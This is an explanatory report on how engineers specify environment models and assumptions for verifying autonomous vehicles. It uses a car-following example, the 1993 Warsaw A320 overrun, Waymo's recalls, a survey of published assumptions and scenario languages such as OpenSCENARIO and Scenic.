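# Specifying the Environment of an Autonomous Vehicle and Composing Its Functional and Statistical Requirements

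## Why must the environment be specified along with the vehicle?

An autonomous vehicle drives itself for part or all of a journey. Cameras, radar and laser scanners collect data about the surroundings, software turns the data into an estimate of the scene, and a controller steers, brakes and accelerates based on that estimate. Verification means finding out whether the vehicle meets its requirements. Engineers do this partly by testing, on roads and in simulation, and partly by mathematical proof, using techniques from a branch of computer science called formal methods.

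Engineers cannot verify an autonomous vehicle on its own. They also need an environment model, a precise description of everything outside the vehicle's control that affects whether it meets its requirements. For a car, this includes other drivers, the road surface, the weather, and the errors that rain or glare cause in sensor readings.

Take a car that follows another car on a highway and must not hit it. Both travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the lead car suddenly brakes to a standstill. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. The follower also covers some ground before its brakes bite, because its sensors, software and brakes take a time $\tau$ to react. As long as the follower brakes no harder than the lead car, it avoids a collision if the gap at the start is larger than

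$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{follower}}} - \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}$$

With a reaction time of half a second, the answer depends heavily on what the engineers are willing to assume:

| Hardest braking by the lead car | Braking the road allows the follower | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | at least 6 m/s² | 15 m |
| 8 m/s² | at least 6 m/s² | 34 m |
| stops dead, as in a crash | at least 6 m/s² | 90 m |
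| 8 m/s² | at least 3 m/s² | 109 m |
| stops dead | at least 3 m/s² | 165 m |
| any | possibly none, as on sheet ice | no gap is enough |

The gaps in the table also depend on the follower's sensors detecting the lead car. If the sensors can miss it altogether, no gap is enough on any road. So designers cannot promise unconditionally that a controller will never hit the car ahead. They can offer a guarantee, which states what the vehicle will do when certain assumptions hold. An assumption is a condition on the environment, or on another component, that must be true for the guarantee to hold.

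### System, environment and property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the standard form of formal verification as a procedure that takes a model $S$ of the system, a model $E$ of its environment, and a property $\Phi$ that the system should have. The procedure returns yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which shows one way events can unfold so that $\Phi$ fails. Some tools also produce a proof when the result is yes.

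"$S$ satisfies $\Phi$ in $E$" has an exact meaning. Let the two models run side by side. At each moment $E$ leaves open a range of possibilities, for instance any braking by the lead car between 0 and 8 m/s². One of them occurs, the controller in $S$ responds, the positions and speeds change, and the next moment begins. A complete sequence of this kind is a run. $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ in $E$ if $\Phi$ is true in every run that the two models can produce together, which logicians write as

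$$S \parallel E \models \Phi$$

In the example, $\Phi$ is the statement that the gap $d(t)$ stays above zero at every time $t$. There are infinitely many runs, since the lead car can brake at any moment and in any pattern. Tests can sample these runs, while a proof can cover all of them, for instance by showing that constant braking at 8 m/s² is the worst the lead car can do and that the follower still avoids a collision. A single run that ends in a collision refutes the claim.

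An environment model of this type specifies what can happen, but not how probable it is. Engineers often make it deliberately loose, so that it includes more behaviour than the real environment can show. A yes is still valid, because the proof covers all the real behaviours. A no may be worthless, though, because the counterexample may describe something that could never occur on a road. Seshia and colleagues point out that loose models have worked well for device drivers and for the protocols that keep a processor's copies of data consistent, where the boundary between system and environment is clear. They expect much more trouble in rush-hour city traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and where a loose model of the listed variables is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification is no longer useful.

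### What a requirement is about

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, had arrived at a similar scheme two decades earlier. Michael Jackson presented it in a 1995 lecture, "The World and the Machine", and developed it with Pamela Zave in the 1997 article "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, which the developers build, from the environment, which they find in place. A requirement $R$ is a condition that the customer wishes to be true in the environment. An environment assertion $E$, also known as domain knowledge, is a condition that holds there whatever the machine does. The specification $S$ covers only the events and states in which machine and environment meet, such as sensor signals and motor commands. The three belong together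 in one relation:

$$E, S \vdash R$$

From the environment assertion and the specification, one can deduce the requirement. (The letter $S$ now stands for a description of what the machine must do, where in Seshia's scheme it stood for a model of the whole system. $R$ does the work of $\Phi$.)

Jackson uses the example of a lift. Passengers want the lift car to stop level with the floor, but the software cannot directly control the car's position. It can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Two facts about the equipment relate the motor and sensor to the car's position: the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor switches off. Software that switches off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below floor level. If the second fact is wrong,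 perhaps because of a worn brake, the lift stops in the wrong place even though the software meets its specification.

Jackson insists that $R$ must follow from $E$ and $S$ with no further knowledge of the environment, so everything the argument relies on must be written down. Looking back on the joint article, Pamela Zave says more strongly that, for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

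In the car-following example, $R$ concerns the distance between two bumpers, but the controller has access only to a radar reading and a brake command. To connect these signals to the distance, $E$ must include the assumptions that the reading is within, say, a metre of the true distance and that a full brake command produces at least 6 m/s² of braking within half a second. The first assumption is about perception, the components that turn sensor data into an estimate of the scene, and the second is about tyres and asphalt. Even a flawless proof about the control software would not establish either assumption.

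### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 flying from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Requirements engineers have used the accident ever since to show how a system can work as its designers specified and still fail because they assumed something false about its environment.

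The aircraft had three ways to slow down on the ground: spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift), reverse thrust from the engines, and wheel brakes. The first two are extremely dangerous in the air, so the designers made them depend on signs that the aircraft had landed. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the report of the official inquiry, lists the conditions. Reverse thrust worked only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed under a load of at least 6,300 kg each. The spoilers deployed only if that condition was met or the wheel speed on both main gears was above 72 knots. The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, worked only when the wheels on both sides were spinning at more than 80% of a reference speed calculated by the braking computer.

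The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and, as the flight manual advised, came in about 20 knots faster than usual. The right main gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The wings were still producing lift, and the left gear did not carry enough weight to compress its shock absorber until nine seconds later, 1,525 metres along. The pilot tried to brake during those nine seconds, but nothing happened. The spoilers and reverse thrust came on once the shock absorber compressed, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that. A commentary from the University of Bielefeld attributes this further delay to aquaplaning, because the tyres slid on a film of water and did not reach the rotational speed that the brakes required. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

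In Jackson's notation, the requirement $R$ was that the braking devices should work when the aircraft is on the ground, and that spoilers and reverse thrust should stay off in the air. The specification $S$ was written in terms of shock absorbers and wheel speeds. The assumption about the environment, $E$, which linked $R$ to $S$, was that an aircraft on the ground has weight on both main gears and wheels that turn. Both parts of $E$ were false during a fast landing on a wet runway. According to Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, the inquiry found that the braking software had operated according to its specification.

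Popular versions of the story are often simpler than this. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, suggests that the accident might have resulted from a single false belief, that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. Daniel Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, writes that reverse thrust depended on pulses from the turning wheels, but warns that his account is simplified. According to the official report, reverse thrust depended only on the shock absorbers. Jackson's lesson still holds. If the designers had stated the critical property in terms of being on the ground, someone might have checked more carefully whether the sensor signals really meant that. The accident had other causes too. The Main Commission faults the crew for disregarding a cockpit display that showed a tailwind above the permitted value, and for trying to brake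 when they should have taken off again.

### Assumptions that are too strong, and too weak

An assumption is strong if it rules out a lot. The Airbus designers made too strong an assumption, so their guarantee held only when landing aircraft pressed down evenly on both sides. Engineers could easily make the same mistake with the two cars. If they assume that the lead car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², they can prove that a gap of 20 metres is safe. The proof is valid, but if the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower will hit it, because it then needs a gap of 34 metres.

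Such assumptions are hard to spot when they look like plain facts. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a handbrake that releases by itself when the driver wants to set off. The controller infers this intention from a rise in engine speed, because a driver who wants to set off presses the accelerator. But an engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so on a hot day the handbrake can release when the driver doesn't intend to move. In the extreme case, assumptions can contradict one another, and then every requirement follows from them because no possible world satisfies them all. Van Lamsweerde's version of the relation therefore requires all the statements to be consistent.

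Leaving something out of a model can also be a strong assumption. If a model of the road doesn't include gravel, the modeled road has no gravel. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) calls the things nobody anticipated at design time "unknown unknowns" and observes that designers cannot model them and can only fall back on expectations. An assumption that is true in one environment also may not hold when the system moves to another. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) cites the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was dependable in that rocket but failed catastrophically in the Ariane 5, where its developers' assumptions about its surroundings no longer held. The report concludes that any claim of dependability should state the environmental assumptions on which it rests.

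Assuming too little about the environment also causes problems. If $E$ allows for a road with no grip, only a car that never moves can satisfy the requirement. Less drastic assumptions can have nearly the same effect. If a car keeps 165 metres clear in front of it on a busy highway, other cars will move into the space. Michael Jackson describes the general problem, which is that the environment sometimes lacks the regularities needed to connect what the machine can sense and do with what the customer wants. Suppose a lift passenger asks for the tenth floor but gets out at the fifth, and the customer wants the lift to cancel the request. No software can do this in an ordinary lift, because the equipment can't identify who pressed which button. Someone has to change the environment or give up the requirement. For the following car, that could mean driving more slowly, adding a sensor, or not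 driving in snow.

The best assumption would therefore be the weakest one that suffices for $\Phi$, and Seshia and colleagues recommend looking for it. They add that the vehicle should be able to check the assumption efficiently while driving, and that any human operator should be able to understand it. These goals conflict. "The road allows braking at 6 m/s²" is close to the weakest sufficient assumption, but it is hard to check without braking. "The road is dry, clean asphalt" is easier to check, but it excludes many damp roads on which the car would have been safe.

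### From the model to the real car

A proof is always about a model. What turns it into a fact about a car on a road? Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of research on computer-controlled physical systems, give the step a precise form. They distinguish four things: the real system $w$, the environment $e$ in which it operates, the model $m$ that engineers analyse at design time, and the data and other materials $x$ that they use in doing so, such as training sets and calibration logs. Together these make up a configuration $u = (w, e, m, x)$. An abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$ is a property of $m$ and $x$, and a proof can establish it without anyone touching a vehicle. An operational guarantee $G$ is a property of $w$ in $e$. The assumption $A$ concerns all four and connects the two sides:

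$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

If the model has the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds for this model and the real system, then the real system has the operational guarantee.

For the two cars, $\hat{G}$ is the theorem that the gap in the model stays above zero. $G$ is the statement that this particular car, with these tyres, does not hit the car in front this afternoon. $A$ contains everything that has to match between the model and reality: the brakes and the road deliver at least 6 m/s², the reaction time is no more than half a second, the lead car brakes no harder than 8 m/s², and the radar is accurate to within the stated error. If any of these is false, the car may still avoid a collision, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it.

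Some assumptions concern data. Li and colleagues give the example of "no distribution shift", the assumption that what the vehicle observes in operation follows the same statistical distribution as the data used to train and calibrate its model. A vehicle trained on data from California but driven in Norway would violate this assumption, and its error rate in California would be a poor guide to its performance in Norway.

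The formula alone does not ensure a useful guarantee. It is trivially true when $A$ is simply $G$, because it then means only that the car will not crash if it does not crash. Li and colleagues require an assumption to be satisfiable and, in principle, falsifiable by observation, but $G$ itself would usually meet both requirements. The formula becomes useful when people can check $A$ more easily than $G$. For example, engineers can measure braking performance on a wet test track instead of waiting to see whether customers crash.

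### Functional and statistical requirements

A functional requirement states what the vehicle must do or avoid in every case that the environment model allows. "Never hit the car ahead" is one example, and Leahy and colleagues give another, which is to stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian the vehicle sees. A statistical requirement bounds how often something may happen, over a stated population of conditions and with a stated confidence. Confidence means how often the statistical procedure would give a correct bound if one repeated it. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of operation, in daylight on major highways, which includes a rate and a population but no confidence.

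A single run that breaks a functional requirement shows that the vehicle does not meet it. For a statistical requirement, such as a rate of one accident per million hours, neither one accident nor a month without accidents is enough to tell. The two kinds of requirement also need different environment models. To prove that the following car never hits the lead car, engineers need to know how hard the lead car can brake. To estimate how often collisions will happen, they need to know how often lead cars brake that hard, on which roads, and at what distance from the car behind.

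Leahy and colleagues argue that engineers have to refine a statistical requirement for the whole vehicle into functional requirements before they can verify it, because collecting enough real-world data would mean operating unverified vehicles for a long time. One car driving around the clock would take 114 years to log a million hours. A thousand cars could do it in six weeks, but they would be on public roads before anyone knew whether they were safe enough. In conventional engineering, engineers do this refinement by working out how reliable each sensor, actuator and controller must be for the whole system to reach the target. Leahy and colleagues expect this method to need changes for vehicles that interpret scenes and plan their own actions.

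"Daylight on major highways" is part of what the car industry calls an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, including roads, weather, traffic and time of day, in which a vehicle is designed to operate. An ODD limits what an environment model has to cover but does not replace the model, because it does not distinguish a lead car that cruises for hours on a dry highway in daylight from one that brakes there at 8 m/s². Engineers make this distinction by writing scenarios, which describe how a traffic situation unfolds over time. A scenario can describe a single case, such as both cars travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres apart, with the lead car braking at 8 m/s² from the third second on. It can also cover many cases by giving a range for each number. The follower meets its functional requirement in such a scenario only if it avoids the lead car for every combination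 of values in the ranges. Estimating the collision rate also requires a probability for each combination.

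## What goes wrong when assumptions about the road are false or unstated?

Some of the best public evidence on false assumptions comes from recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and provide a remedy. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can usually apply the remedy as a software update. It also writes the reports, so any explanation in them is its own. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo gave no cause there in its filings on school buses, construction zones, flooded roads and gates, so readers have to piece together its explanations from other parts of the form.

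### Stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, as CBS News noted in *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus violations*. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The feature caused no trouble of this kind until 20 August 2025, when Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path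 while the bus's lights were still flashing. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and went ahead before the bus had folded in its stop arm.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated every affected car so that keeping clear of other vehicles no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Even without a collision, the behaviour could still endanger students. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the school district in Austin, Texas, described a recording of a Waymo car passing a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

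The incidents continued after the update. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall had fixed the problem. The agency said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the update complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

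The update may have reduced the incidents despite NHTSA's finding. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. If incidents had continued through that year at a quarter of their earlier monthly rate, most of them would still have come after the update. NHTSA also investigated more than the behaviour that led to the recall. The recall concerned cars that yielded to a bus and then set off too early, but NHTSA's letter to Waymo asked about any car that passed a bus with its stop arm out, or one that was only preparing to load. Some of the later incidents may therefore have a different cause, which the query is meant to determine.

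### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes its next large problem, which was with road works. In Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs six times and entered construction zones that the road authorities had planned in advance. In the San Francisco Bay Area, on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way.

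Waymo says that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, it says, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher among hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures beforehand. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

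By October, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None led to a collision or injury. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country, and in November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It is still working on a fix. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo says that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, which doesn't explain why the cars did so.

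Another incident before the ban involved a rolling road block. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, explains that a police car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes, so that no one can pass and workers further ahead have time to clear the road. A Waymo car tried to pass anyway and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan was also confused on first meeting a rolling road block, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car. Hogan argues that driving is social as well as rule-based, and that robotaxis do well in normal conditions but have trouble with the unexpected.

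The two-car model from the previous section has the same omission. In that model, the police car is a slow lead car whose braking stays within the assumed limits. A follower that overtakes it without touching it meets the requirement "never hit the car ahead". The model has no variable for whether the lead car is ordering everyone to stay behind it, so a correct proof about the distance between the cars would not rule out overtaking the police car.

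Waymo filed a second recall of the same fleet in November, over how its cars behave at intersections where police officers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car may have stopped treating the signal as valid when it could no longer detect the officer, although Waymo's public statement does not confirm this. Waymo finished a software update for the problem on 6 November, about two weeks before filing the recall.

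### Floodwater, chains and gates

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. As Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might do the same on other fast roads. As an interim remedy, it narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding.

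An earlier recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles and concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers across the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributes them to how the software detected the barrier or responded to the detection, but does not specify which.

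### Which assumptions failed?

An environment model can omit a variable, allow too narrow a range of values for one, or include a wrong assumption about how other people behave. The table sorts the cases by these three errors. The sorting and the assumptions in the second column are interpretations, because Waymo's filings describe software defects and do not list what its engineers assumed about the road.

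| What the car met | Assumption that may have been false | Type of error | Evidence that the software was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | A bus that seems blocked wants the car to move | Expectation of behaviour | The problem began with a software release |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | A ramp on the map is open | Missing variable | The car missed signs that were there |
| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area | A lane is open if the car can fit into it | Missing variable | Waymo says the software may have ranked hazards wrongly |
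| Rolling road block | Drivers may overtake a slow police car | Expectation of behaviour | None published |
| Officer hidden from view | An officer who is out of sight is no longer directing traffic | Expectation of behaviour | A software update was the remedy |
| Flooded road | Water on a fast road is shallow enough to cross slowly | Range of values | The car had detected that the water might be too deep |
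| Chains and gates | Nothing thin or hanging blocks the road | Missing variable | Waymo says either detection or response failed |

Some rows could also fit another category. For instance, the hidden officer could be a missing variable if the model recorded only whether an officer was visible, and not whether one was in charge of the intersection.

The last column supports the rival reading that Waymo's engineers modelled the environment correctly and the software failed in it. The school bus incidents are good evidence for this. As far as anyone has reported, Waymo's software changed between July and September 2025 and the buses' behaviour did not. The engineers surely knew the law on school buses, since the cars usually began by yielding. The flood is an even clearer case. If the software detects that the water may be too deep and the car drives on, the designers had evidently thought of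 deep water.

But a driverless car also contains descriptions of its environment, such as its map and its predictions of what a bus will do next. These are part of the system, so a wrong prediction is a software fault. It can also make an assumption false, because assumptions can be about other components. In Waymo's software, the part that decided when to set off relied on the part that predicted what others would do. It depended on an assumption something like "if the predictions show that the car is blocking a bus, then it really is blocking one". On Waymo's account, this held well enough until 20 August 2025 and then stopped holding. The software that relied on it could have become unsafe without changing. Waymo's remedy fits this reading, because it made the car wait for the bus even when the predictions suggest that the car is in the way.

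With a written environment model, engineers could decide between the two readings by running the software in the model and checking whether the car enters the flooded road. If it does, the software is at fault. If the car behaves correctly in the model but not on the real road, the model is wrong. They might also find that the requirement was incomplete, as with the road block. Without a written model, nobody can run this test, and even the company's own engineers may disagree about what they assumed.

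The public evidence favors the rival reading for the flood, and supports it at least as well as the alternative for the lanes in the Bay Area, where Waymo itself points to a wrong choice of priorities. The road block and the hidden officer look more like gaps in the description of the environment, because a car could track every vehicle perfectly and still do the wrong thing. The ramps in Phoenix and the gates could be either. The remedies are only weak evidence of the cause, since a company can correct a false assumption by changing the software, and can work around faulty software by keeping its cars off certain roads, as Waymo did after the flood.

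All of these cases come from Waymo. A list of recalls contains only failures, so it cannot show how often assumptions fail per mile or how Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'.

### What researchers write down

Researchers who prove guarantees usually have to state at least some of their assumptions. Li and colleagues, whose formula for transferring a guarantee from a model to a real system appeared in the previous section, collected these stated assumptions from 104 papers on cars and other machines, published between 2014 and 2024. Of the papers, 43 are about verification, 36 about control, and 25 about runtime assurance (checking and enforcing guarantees while a system operates).

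The survey used grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers develop categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. Li and colleagues first searched each paper for guarantees and the conditions attached to them, using cue words such as "assume", "given" and "provided that". They left out statements that no observation could contradict, such as an assumption that the environment "behaves reasonably". This left 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They then developed labels on a pilot batch of papers, revised them until the definitions no longer overlapped, and applied them to all the statements. There were 14 labels for assumptions and 9 for guarantees, and a statement could have more than one. Finally, they grouped the assumption labels into four categories: physical, modelling, interface and estimation, and external constraints.

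In the car-following example, "the lead car brakes no harder than 8 m/s²" would be labelled as an assumption about the environment and other agents. "The radar reading is within a metre of the true distance" is about sensing, and "the follower reacts within half a second" is about timing. "The gap at the start is at least 34 metres" is about the conditions in which the system starts or operates. Li and colleagues found that safety was the most common guarantee, but that it often depended on starting conditions like this one. A proof for starting gaps of at least 34 metres doesn't cover a car that cuts in 15 metres ahead.

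Modelling accounted for the largest share of the assumptions, at 53.8%, such as the assumption that a set of equations matches the real machine closely enough over a stated range of conditions. Sensing and perception together accounted for only 8.5%. Li and colleagues also tried to write each assumption as a formula and recorded which elements of formal language it needed, from a list of 21 that included arithmetic, logic, time and probability. Terms for uncertainty made up 14.1% of the elements recorded. Most assumptions needed mainly algebra, as in "braking is at most 8 m/s²", and did not specify how likely the values were.

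The low share for sensing and perception could mean that few of the papers involve cameras or radar, or that the papers rely on them without stating what they assume about them. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers often underspecify these assumptions and rarely state any about neural networks. Among other things, they ask researchers to describe and test the limits of sensing and perception. Counting statements doesn't measure how much each one matters. For example, one assumption that the car detects every closed lane could matter more than a dozen about the equations of motion.

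The survey offers little direct evidence about what companies do. It covers academic papers, mostly from conferences on control, robotics and verification, which Li and colleagues chose partly because they contained clear guarantees. It therefore can't show whether companies keep internal lists of assumptions. It also left out research on interaction between people and machines, which would probably include assumptions about police officers and their hand signals. The findings matter for industry mainly when a company adopts one of the published methods. The company then has to work out any assumptions about perception that the paper left unstated, and Waymo's filings on ramps, construction zones and gates all list a failure to recognise something as a cause or a possible cause.

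## How is a model of the road environment written?

Engineers can state their assumptions about the road in several notations, which differ in how much detail they specify. The least detailed only list the conditions in which a vehicle may drive. Scenario languages describe how a situation unfolds, and a computer can run or analyze the most detailed models. The same situation, such as a lead car braking in rain, is written differently in each.

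### Lists of conditions

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), is the international standard for describing an operational design domain. It divides the domain's conditions into scenery (roads, signs and other things that stay in place), environmental conditions (weather, light and radio connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Each class has more specific attributes, such as road surface or rainfall rate.

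The standard grew out of a British document, BSI's *PAS 1883* (2020), which shows how to write an ODD either as a checklist or in stylised sentences. The checklist is easier to fill in, but it can miss dependencies, for example if a car may use motorways only when it isn't raining. In the sentence format, the ODD of the following car might include these lines:

> For drivable area type, we allow [motorways].
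> For rainfall, we allow [light rain, moderate rain].
> In rainfall, we do not allow [speeds above 108 km/h].

Words like "moderate" need numerical definitions. BSI suggests calling rain light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and a cloudburst above that. *Ontology-based Structuring of the Operational Domain* (Neurohr, Westhofen and Böde) defines heavy rain as at least 20 mm per hour, so a shower of 10 mm per hour is heavy under BSI's definition but not under this one. BSI also requires developers to state the period and area over which they average rainfall, because the rain falling on the car at a given moment may be much heavier than the average.

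Leaving detail out of an ODD makes it cover more conditions. Under ISO's rules, a developer who allows an attribute also allows everything below it in the hierarchy, so an ODD that permits "rainfall" without further detail includes cloudbursts. In April 2025, the industry standards association ASAM released OpenODD, a machine-readable format for ODDs. According to ASAM (2025), engineers can write the same ODD as a spreadsheet or in a scenario language and translate between the two.

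The taxonomy covers much of what Waymo's cars had trouble with. BSI's version has entries for flooded roadways, road works and the presence of police vehicles. But the police entry records only whether a vehicle is there, not whether it is running a rolling road block.

### Descriptions of what happens

Scenario languages add the events. One widely used standard is OpenSCENARIO DSL, also from ASAM. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction* distinguishes four levels of detail, which for the lead car might look like this:

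| Level | The lead car brakes in rain |
|---|---|
| Functional | An ordinary sentence: "the car ahead brakes hard in the rain" |
| Abstract | A formal description: on any road, any vehicle ahead in the same lane slows to a standstill while it rains |
| Logical | Ranges: a gap of 30 to 60 m, 2.5 to 7.6 mm of rain per hour, 4 to 10 seconds to stop |
| Concrete | One case: a gap of 40 m, 5 mm per hour, 5 seconds to stop, and an exact path for each car |

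Scenario A is a concretisation of scenario B if B permits everything that A permits. A tool can move a scenario down the table by choosing values, but going from the second row to the third always loses some of what the scenario permits. ASAM points out that no finite set of logical scenarios can replace an abstract one, because even a single map has endless combinations of places and speeds.

In OpenSCENARIO DSL, a logical version with fixed rain could be written roughly as follows:

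```
scenario lead_brakes_in_rain:
    follower: vehicle
    lead: vehicle
    do parallel(duration: 20s):
        environment.rain(intensity: 5.0mmph)
        follower.drive()
        serial:
            lead.drive(duration: [2s..5s]) with:
                speed(108kph)
                lane(same_as: follower, at: start)
                position([30..60]m, ahead_of: follower, at: start)
            lead.drive(duration: [4s..10s]) with:
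                speed(0kph, at: end)
```

ASAM (2024) explains that such a program describes what should happen and that the tool works out how. The ranges can include impossible cases. If the author had allowed the lead car to stop in 2 seconds, it would have to brake at 15 m/s², which ordinary tyres can't do even on dry asphalt. A program can also leave the effects of weather unspecified. In ASAM's *Environment actions*, the rain command has a single parameter of its own, the intensity. Whether 5 mm of rain per hour makes the road slippery depends on the simulator, or on something else the author adds.

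*Using Traffic Sequence Charts for the Development of HAVs* (Damm, Kemper and colleagues, 2018) proposes Traffic Sequence Charts, a formal language made of pictures. Each picture, called a spatial view, shows symbols for cars, lane markings and obstacles, and their relative placement is a condition that must remain true for as long as the view lasts. For the braking lead car, an engineer could draw one view with the lead car cruising 30 to 60 metres ahead, follow it with a second in which the car slows down, and add a time limit; rain would need its own symbol.

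Because the charts have an exact meaning, software can look for contradictions among them. Becker (2025), in *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*, translates charts into constraints and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy all the constraints. Existing results suggest that no algorithm can decide consistency in the full sense for every set of charts, so Becker tests weaker conditions. Any contradiction the test finds is real, but charts that pass may still conflict. Becker tried the method on German overtaking rules and on parts of the United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping.

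### A program that draws scenes

None of the descriptions so far includes how likely each case is. Scenic, a programming language that Daniel Fremont and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds probabilities. A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes and over how they develop, and each execution draws one. Here is the lead car again, with explanations after the # signs:

```
param map = localPath('motorway.xodr')    # the road network
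model scenic.domains.driving.model        # defines cars, lanes, braking

param rain = Range(2.5, 7.6)              # mm per hour, all values equally likely

behavior CruiseThenBrake(delay, strength):
    do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=30) for delay seconds
    while True:
        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(strength)

ego = new Car on road, with speed 30      # the follower, run by the software under test

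lead = new Car ahead of ego by Range(30, 60),   # gap in metres
    with speed 30,
    with behavior CruiseThenBrake(Range(2, 5),  # seconds until it brakes
        TruncatedNormal(0.6, 0.2, 0, 1))        # brake pedal: 0 = off, 1 = full

require (distance from lead to intersection) > 300   # discard scenes near junctions
terminate after 20 seconds
```

The `require` line is an assumption about the environment, not a requirement on the follower, because Scenic discards any draw that violates it and draws again. A requirement such as "never hit the car ahead" would go into a separate check on each finished run. Scenic passes the rain value to the simulator as a number, and the simulator must be set up to use it.

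In this program the rain and the braking are independent. Real drivers may brake more gently in heavier rain, and an engineer with data on this could make the braking distribution depend on the rain. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta note in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* that Scenic can deliberately generate rare events. This is useful for finding faults, but the share of simulated runs that end in a collision then no longer estimates the corresponding share on the road. Scenic programs can also serve as the environment in verification, as in the later framework ScenicProver.

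### Four kinds of model, and what each allows one to conclude

Models that a computer can run or analyse differ mainly in how they treat what engineers don't know. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of model | What it might contain about the lead car | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-deterministic | It may brake at any moment, at any rate up to 8 m/s² | There is no collision in any run the model allows |
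| Probabilistic | In each minute, it brakes dangerously with probability 0.0001 | The probability of a collision, if the 0.0001 is right |
| Uncertain probabilities | The same probability lies between 0.00005 and 0.0002 | An upper limit on the probability of a collision, if the true value is in the range |
| Learned from traffic data | It behaves like the cars in the recordings | An estimate for traffic like the recorded traffic, as far as the model reproduces it |

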